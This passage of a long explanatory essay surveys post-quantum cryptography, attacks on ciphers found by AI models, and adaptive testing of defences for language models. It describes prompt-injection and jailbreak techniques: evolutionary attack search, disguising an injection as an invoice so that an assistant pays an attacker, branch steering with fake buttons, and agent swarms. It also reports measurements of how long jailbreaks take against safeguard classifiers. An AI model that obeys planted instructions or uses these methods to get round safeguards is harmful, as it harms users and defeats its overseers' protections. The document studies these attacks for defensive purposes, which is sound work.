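An attacker who learns only one of the two secrets still can't compute *K*, so the encryption stays secure if either part does. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE this way on real web connections, combining it with an elliptic-curve key exchange. Anyone who recorded that traffic and now breaks SIKE must still break the elliptic-curve exchange to read it.

Suppose an analyst estimates a 30% chance that a quantum computer will break the elliptic curve while the data is still sensitive, and a 5% chance that someone will break ML-KEM. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both parts fail is 1.5%. They may not be fully independent, since a general advance in mathematics could weaken both. A bug in the surrounding software could also expose the final key. Including the elliptic curve adds little data, since a common elliptic-curve public key takes up 32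 bytes, compared with 1,184 for the middle version of ML-KEM.

Cryptographers still disagree about whether ML-KEM should be used alone or combined with another algorithm. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes an argument for using it alone. The argument is that no known attack at the sizes in use gains anything from the special structure of ML-KEM's lattices, and that ML-KEM has a kind of proof, which RSA and elliptic curves lack, linking the difficulty of random cases to that of the hardest ones.

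SIKE weakens the first point, because for 11 years no serious attack on it was known either. The second point only describes what happens as keys grow, so it may guarantee little at a particular key size. Lattices have had far more study than SIKE's curves ever had, which is a good reason to use ML-KEM. But a second protection adds only 32 bytes, so the extra study is a weak reason to leave it out.

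### Attacks found by AI systems

In 2026 AI systems began to find new attacks on ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with restricted access. None of these attacks broke a cipher in the form people use.

| Target | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
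| HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | HAWK-256, a small test version | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | A method from 2013 | 200–800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ message pairs and 2⁸⁶ operations | Under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ message pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical |

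The HAWK result had the largest consequences. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK was the only lattice scheme among nine signature candidates in the third round of a NIST selection process. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make the keys much easier to recover, but they hadn't found one. Human experts had reviewed the scheme for two years when the model found such a symmetry in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One copy of the model had rejected the idea as unworkable before another got it to work.

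The attack on HAWK-256 takes 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times less work than the best earlier one and runs within hours. It still cannot practically break the larger versions meant for real use, but their security margin is far smaller than their designers had believed. Doubling the key size would have restored the margin but removed HAWK's main advantage, its efficiency. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026).

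Green notes that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had. Its supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices. If such results become common, attackers will be able to buy some of the inventiveness that designers have found hard to include in a threat model. Designers can also buy it and use it to look for attacks before they publish a scheme.

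Green was less impressed by the AES result. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so the speed-up is only theoretical. The model produced the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK and LEA attacks are much easier to check, because anyone with the code can pick a random key and see whether the program recovers it. This difference matters because Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model's reputation.

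On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers, with results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time rises much more slowly with key size than that of earlier methods, but at the sizes in use it is far slower than they are. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* cites an estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations wouldn't be enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards.

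Two hypothetical attacks show how both statements can be true. Suppose one takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size *n*, and the other takes *n*¹⁰⁰. The second's step count grows more slowly in the long run, but at *n* = 128 the first takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the second takes 2⁷⁰⁰. The second becomes faster only when *n* is close to 1,000.

The estimate came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent researchers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel expects improvements to the algorithm soon but can't yet say whether these could ever threaten the real standards. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes keys smaller, while its other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The Block's *'A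 complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes critics who thought the company had frightened people for no reason.

The review group still recommended moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old schemes with far fewer resources. It also recommended hybrids, the highest security level each application can support, and systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly. It wanted NIST to standardize schemes based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient. These measures are meant to protect against attacks that nobody has found yet, and the group was asking users to accept slower speeds and larger keys in return.

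On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't name the systems affected. The agencies may have meant only the results that Anthropic had just published, but outsiders can't check, much as DES users in 1977 couldn't find out why IBM had chosen the cipher's S-boxes.

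## Testing AI defences against attackers who adapt

Outsiders usually attack a new cipher for years before anyone relies on it. Most defences for AI models have faced a much easier test, in which their designers ran attacks that other people had already published and counted how many succeeded. An adaptive attack, designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces, usually succeeds far more often.

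### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers reported in 2013 that they could fool accurate image classifiers this way. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier then classified the image as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

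Goodfellow's explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight, adds the results and answers "panda" if the total is positive. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01, and change every number by 1/255, the smallest step that most image files can record. If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.015. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the same way:

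150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

This moves the total 388 times as far with changes of the same size. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this for small changes.

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT turned the minimax rule into a way of training models. Let θ be the model's weights, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and Δ the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss *L* is large when the model is wrong. Training looks for

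min over θ of E over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ ∈ Δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

E is the expected value, or average, over the images the model will be given. The designer therefore assumes the worst change to each image but averages over the images, much as Goldwasser and Micali considered every attacker but averaged over keys. A common choice of Δ lets the attacker change each number by up to 8/255.

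For each batch of images, the training program searches for the allowed changes that raise the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Madry's team tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their best model classified 87% of ordinary images correctly and about 46% of attacked ones. With standard training, the same network scored 95% on ordinary images and under 5% on attacked ones.

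Testers can't try every change in Δ, so they run a search and record the largest loss they find. The true maximum may be higher but not lower, so a poor search makes a defence look better than it is.

### Three rounds of broken image defences

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and got past all ten. The designers had mostly tested their detectors on images made to fool only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

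The next year they and Anish Athalye studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to compute. The gradient shows how to change an input so that the loss rises fastest, and most attacks follow it. A defence might, for example, round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier behind the rounding is still easy to fool. An attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there and then try the resulting input on the real system. The three researchers used methods like this to break six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

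By 2020 designers knew they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, and many tried. Florian Tramèr and three colleagues took thirteen defences that had been tested this way and broke them all. The designers had often adjusted a standard attack to one part of their defence and stopped when it failed. No single attack would have beaten every defence, so Tramèr's team had to design a separate attack for each.

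The attackers chose which defences to examine, so the counts don't give a failure rate for the whole field. Madry's training method was among the nine defences in the 2018 study, and its measured accuracy held up against the attacks.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, found the same testing error in work on language models. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

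| Defence | How it works | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimized to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
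| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and compares the actions | 95% |

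Their attacks all followed one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each works, keeps the best and uses them to make new ones. They ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to replace. They were the least reliable, because changing a word is a jump and a gradient describes small steps.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when an attack works. For each case it had 32 sessions of five attempts.
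- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising attacks, generation after generation.
- People write attacks by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges.

The attacker's access to the model also came in three levels. With full access, the attacker could read the weights and compute gradients. At the next level, the attacker saw only the model's outputs and their probabilities. At the lowest level, the attacker saw only the final output.

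The human attackers collectively beat every challenge. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared the methods, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases and the humans in all of them. A defence can therefore survive an automated search and still be weak. The comparison was between one program and hundreds of people competing for money, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

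MetaSecAlign's measured robustness depended heavily on the test. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in a standard set of fixed attacks and 96% of the time under the evolutionary search. Training the model on known attacks had given it little protection against others.

Attacks on MELON provide a rare measurement of how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. MELON runs an agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending e-mail) once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions both times, they probably came from planted text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked. When they did know, as designers should assume under Kerckhoffs's principle, they found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and their success rate rose to 95%.

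These percentages count cases in which an attacker eventually succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often a single attempt succeeds. They also come from different benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using them to rank the defences. Some attacks on detectors used the detector's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. But the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated graders can be fooled. The gap between near zero and 90% is also too large for these details to explain.

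### A day on a cluster

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They wanted to find out whether each defence worked, and an attack that fails because the tester ran out of money doesn't show that. Practical ciphers also depend on limits to the attacker's computing power, but Nasr and colleagues say the amounts are very different. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as computationally hard to break, in the sense cryptographers mean, if an attacker can beat it by running a cluster of graphics chips for 24 hours.

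A defence that attackers can break in a day on rented equipment is weaker than DES was in 1998, when the EFF's machine took days to find a key.

An attacker may also be able to reuse one attack on a language model against many people. If a day on a cluster costs $10,000 and produces a planted text that works on 1,000 people's assistants, the attack costs $10 per victim. A search for a cipher key has to start again for each key. A cipher designer can also make that search about a million times harder by adding 20 bits to the key, but nobody knows of a similar adjustment for a language model.

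A defence that costs attackers $10,000 to break can still be useful if they stand to gain only $500. Its designers need to make a different claim, stating the price and explaining why attackers won't pay it.

### Attackers that improve with each new model

An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the amount of computing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. In coding tasks, adaptive prompt injections against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%. The actual rates were lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others.

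A year later, attacks written by human competitors succeeded less than 1% of the time when testers reused them on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker to test whether newer models were still vulnerable.

The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 injections, read a list of the best ones so far and leave notes for the others. In each of 100 scenarios, a model was using software tools for a user, and the last tool result contained the injected text. The attack succeeded if the model then made an unrelated tool call with the right details, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutor.

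Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, did best. With Argon also acting as the attacker, it withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of scenarios, and three leading models with downloadable weights each resisted in 1%.

These results depended heavily on the attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the swarm, Argon resisted the attacks in all or nearly all scenarios for 150 attempts. A tester with only that attacker could have reported that Argon was secure. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon, as the attacker, was better than Gemini 3.8 Flash at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the user's task, and that its agents converged on promising ideas sooner.

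Two choices in the set-up probably raised the success rates. The team switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the unwanted actions were mostly harmless, so a model that had learned to avoid damage was less likely to refuse them. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with the outside defences on, a version of the swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with two for an earlier published attack. The results still suggest that a robustness score goes out of date when a better attacker appears, even if the defended model stays the same.

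### Separating commands from data

Databases once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could include commands of their own. Narisetty and colleagues recall that developers solved this by setting the command's structure before adding the visitor's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. The database could then treat the visitor's text only as data. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream, with no reliable boundary between them, so some designers have built the boundary outside the model.

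CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two language models and an ordinary interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted material but can't use tools. The interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against fixed rules before every action.

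Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. The first model writes a program that opens the file, has the second model extract the account number and the amount, and sends the money. Text planted in the file can't add a step, because the program was complete before anything read the file. The planted text could still replace the account number with a thief's. A rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has provided would prevent this, but it would also block a genuine payment to a new supplier until the user approved it.

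CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as much text. No injection within their threat model succeeded. But the benchmark used fixed attacks, the kind of test that had misled the designers of the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL, which five of them had helped to design.

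*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences adaptively by giving a language model six rounds to improve each injection. The attacking model received only each version's success rate and was not told which defence it faced. The table shows results for assistants built on GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily misled model.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
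|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (removes suspected injections) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent (limits which tools the agent may use) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE (checks where sensitive values came from) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard removed the fixed attack's obvious commands every time. The adaptive attack rewrote one of them as an ordinary-looking invoice with the attacker's account as the payee. Nothing in the text looked like a command, so PIGuard let it through and the assistant paid. CaMeL checks where the account number came from, so it doesn't have to recognize that an invoice is suspicious.

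Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models, and adaptive attacks succeeded 0.0–1.8% of the time. But assistants using CaMeL completed only 26–53% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63–90% for undefended assistants. ROPE protected assistants nearly as well and reduced their usefulness much less, although several of the researchers who ran the tests also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

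The security result fits CaMeL's design, but the attacker was weak. It had a small budget and didn't know what it was attacking, so the test doesn't show what a well-funded expert with the source code could do. That attacker would probably look for gaps in the rules or for requests that undo the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes one such request, in which a user asks the assistant to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model responded by writing a program that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. With CaMeL's rules switched off, an injection then succeeded.

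The same reruns show that much of CaMeL's protection comes from its rules. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL blocked every attack when the rules were in place, but it became far less useful. Somebody also has to write the rules for each new set of tools. For this reason, Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of a second, more open-ended benchmark. They cite earlier tests on that benchmark in which CaMeL let no attacks succeed but completed no tasks.

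Vague requests weaken other defences too. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left for outside material to specify. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of cases when the user had specified everything, and in 54% when the user had asked for something like "do all the tasks on my to-do list". The model has to follow the instructions on the list to do what the user asked, so no filter can tell an attacker's item from a genuine one just by detecting that it contains an instruction.

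Progent also withstood a modest attack in an independent test by Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe. The test used a small open model, and its results haven't been peer-reviewed. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to trick the model that updates Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that disguising the injection also made the assistant less likely to obey it, so the low figure may reflect a poor attack. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

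### Choices the attacker can still influence

CaMeL's separation is harder to keep when an assistant operates a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so its plan needs branches for the different things that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that such a plan still prevents an attacker from adding new steps. However, an attacker can display a fake button that leads the assistant down a dangerous branch of the existing plan, an attack called branch steering.

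Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested branch steering on 101 tasks. The attack succeeded on 94.4% of tasks with ordinary assistants and 89.5% with the basic two-model design, so the separation alone barely helped. They propose fixing in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. This brings back the bill-paying problem, because the limits have to exclude the attacker's choices but allow the ones the user needs.

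Using several assistants together creates another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attacker who plants an injection in a database, which one assistant then passes to another. If the first assistant's labels aren't passed along with the text, the second has no record that the text came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL guarantees security only for particular actions under particular rules. It doesn't try to stop planted text from producing a misleading summary, because a summary is text and not an action. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels. In one, an attacker causes an error that depends on private data, so anyone who can see whether the program stopped learns something about that data. The attacks on TLS used error behaviour in much the same way.

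### A guarantee for small changes

Some defences have certified robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no attack in Δ can succeed. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, is a leading method for images. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If *p* is above one half, no change shorter than *R* can alter the answer, where

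*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. Φ⁻¹(*p*) comes from the bell curve. It is the number of standard deviations above the average that has a fraction *p* of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies are classified as a panda, then

*R* = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Altering the image by a length *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. The panda's share falls most if the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to this shift. In that case it is still Φ(2.33 − *r*/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a fraction. The share is 91% for a change of length 0.5 and falls to 50% at 1.16, where another answer could be equally common.

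This proof holds however much computing power the attacker has and, unlike the proofs for public-key encryption, doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve. But the designer has to estimate *p* from a sample of perhaps 100,000 noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

A change of length 1.16 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, it changes each by 0.003, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1, for a length of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker or a slight rotation changes the image by far more. Adding more noise increases the guaranteed radius but makes the image harder to recognize. Cohen's team could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images from a large standard collection.

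Sentences don't have lengths of this kind, so guarantees for language models need a different Δ. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues considered attackers who add tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request, up to a fixed limit. If the limit is 20, their method checks the full text and the 20 versions made by deleting one to 20 tokens from the end, and blocks the request if a filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the method blocks any request the filter would have caught alone. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who reword the request.

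### The objection that real attackers do something else

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and four colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued that research on tiny image changes had become disconnected from real security problems. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer can use any message that sells the product, so they don't start with a fixed one and alter it imperceptibly. If a classifier gets 1% of ordinary images wrong, an attacker who can choose the image needs about 100 tries on average to find a mistake. Gilmer's group wanted researchers to say who the attacker was, what they could do, and why they would bother with small changes.

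In 2022 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry made a related complaint, that real attackers don't compute gradients. They described attackers who get past machine-learning systems with simple tricks, and said this was why companies hadn't prioritised the defences in research papers. The surveys of bank fraud that Anderson and Needham cited in the 1990s also suggested that attackers used simple methods.

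Carlini and several other researchers replied in 2019 that worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker, because they show how badly a system could fail and how far its perception is from a person's. Another reply follows from the minimax formula. A real attacker who can make any change can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes fails against that attacker too. This argument justifies small-change attacks better than small-change defences, because a guarantee against tiny changes gives almost no assurance against someone with a sticker. Gilmer's objection is therefore strongest against certificates like the one for the panda.

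It is weaker against the tests on language models. An attacker who plants text on a web page can write anything, and so could the people in Nasr's competition, who won without computing gradients. The gradient method also needs many queries, typically 256,000 to produce an ending of 20 tokens.

Ma and colleagues think that Nasr's tests show only whether someone can break a defence in principle, because a typical attacker can't watch an assistant's reasoning or read a detector's scores. When Ma's team gave their own attacking model such information about PIGuard, the model's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on avoiding the detector and wrote injections that the assistant ignored. A better attacker would have done at least as well as before, since it could have ignored the extra information, so the drop reflects this attacker's weakness more than the value of secrecy.

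Testing against a fixed set of known attacks can still be useful to a company that mainly faces people copying old attacks from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers. But doing well on such a test doesn't show that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

Strong attacks are also getting easier to mount. When Kurakin and colleagues ran their swarm on GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, the swarm beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was running without its outside defences, in about 89% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The same attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in only about 3% of scenarios.

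## Measuring how long misuse safeguards hold

A company that offers a model to the public can't credibly claim that nobody will ever get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden requests in a field, such as biological weapons, while an ordinary one may work only once. Developers therefore claim only that getting past the safeguards takes more time, skill or money than most attackers will put in.

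OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes this approach to biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI worries less about one answer getting past one layer of protection, because it expects that a person making a weapon would need repeated, tailored help at many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow that person down. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody can test it directly without attempting to make a weapon.

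### Units for the price of an attack

Cryptographers count the operations an attack needs, and the count is the same whoever runs the attack. Jailbreaks have no comparable unit, so testers use several imperfect ones:

- *Expert hours* are the time a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak.
- *Queries* are the requests testers send for each serious weakness they find.
- *The share of forbidden questions answered* comes from a fixed list, usually of five to ten questions. A grading program compares each answer with one from a model without safeguards.
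- *Loss of usefulness* is the damage a jailbreak does to the model's own abilities.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how much two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it scored 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The first jailbreak therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half. An attacker who uses the first gets a much worse assistant, but the difference between the two suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy even less.

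Hours and queries measure the cost of finding a jailbreak. Using one that somebody else has published can take minutes.

### How Constitutional Classifiers learn

Anthropic has published detailed figures of this kind for its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters around a language model. The developers start with a written list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

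*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the developers train the filters. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for every category on the list. The developers use other programs to translate and paraphrase these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. They add harmless questions so that the filters also learn what to let through. One filter checks what the user sends. The other scores the model's answer after every token and can stop it before it is finished. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and retrain the filters.

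### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

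Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers pooled each person's reports, the best participant matched the unguarded model's detail on six questions. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer. Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading program more than the filters, so their scores probably exaggerate how much useful information participants obtained.

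Sharma's team also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. If a project has ten steps that each need a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call their model illustrative, and it leaves out other sources of information, such as a colleague who could supply four answers when the AI gives only six.

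The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the bounty tested a system too restrictive for practical use. A revised version used 23.7% more compute than an unguarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The revised version blocked over 95% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, those attacks were a fixed set, and tests on fixed sets had also overstated the strength of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

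In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added safeguards to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

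The 3,700 hours are the combined effort of everyone who took part, most of whom failed, so an attacker wouldn't need to spend that long. The winning entry came from a team of two, who could have spent at most 336 hours between them in seven days, less than a tenth of the total.

Other features of the challenge made attacks easier than they would be in reality. Participants learned at once from a grading program whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might learn this only by following the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who kept triggering the filters, and retrain the filters once it noticed a successful attack.

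### A cheaper version

The 2025 filters judged questions and answers separately, and further testing found weaknesses in this approach. Cunningham's team replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. The new filter needed 50% more computation, so the team then looked for ways to use it less often.

The final system begins with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it runs, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger filter. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the filter.

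The table compares four versions. A high-risk weakness is a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost of the filters (2025 design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Queries sent | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters, as in 2025 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
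| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail. Cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts of weaknesses are so small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries should have turned up about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses, and testers found one. If the final system were no better, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The one they found took 30 hours, close to the 33-hour average for the previous version. The versions also guarded different models, and the bounty's questions and payments changed between rounds.

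A stronger reason for caution is that the bounty measured only what its own participants could do. None of them fully broke the version with two filters in sequence, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it. The testers needed substantial effort and automated tools, both of which a serious attacker could also have.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and it includes requests that the filter was right to block. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and 100 of them come from people trying to make weapons. The filter blocks 50,000 requests, so at least 49,900 of those blocks are mistakes. Each mistake may take only a minute of a user's time, but Sharma and colleagues found that their revised filters raised refusals more for questions about chemistry, which would affect students and working chemists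 most. A developer can always make a filter harder to beat by having it block more, as the prototype did, so attack time is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading AI systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Its experts searched each for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They found one in the first system in ten minutes, because a publicly known attack still worked. The second system took them more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

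This comparison covers two systems in one of the best-defended fields, and attack times elsewhere have risen much less. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) put the attack time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to attack, since users can switch off outside filters and fine-tune the models to stop refusing.

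More capable models didn't reliably resist attacks better. The institute found, using results from a public competition, that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defences. If that is right, attack times could fall again at a company that cut back on this work.

Seven hours of work by an expert who charges $200 an hour would cost an attacker only $1,400. The safeguard's value depends much less on this cost than on how few people have the skill to break it and how quickly the developer notices and blocks a new jailbreak.

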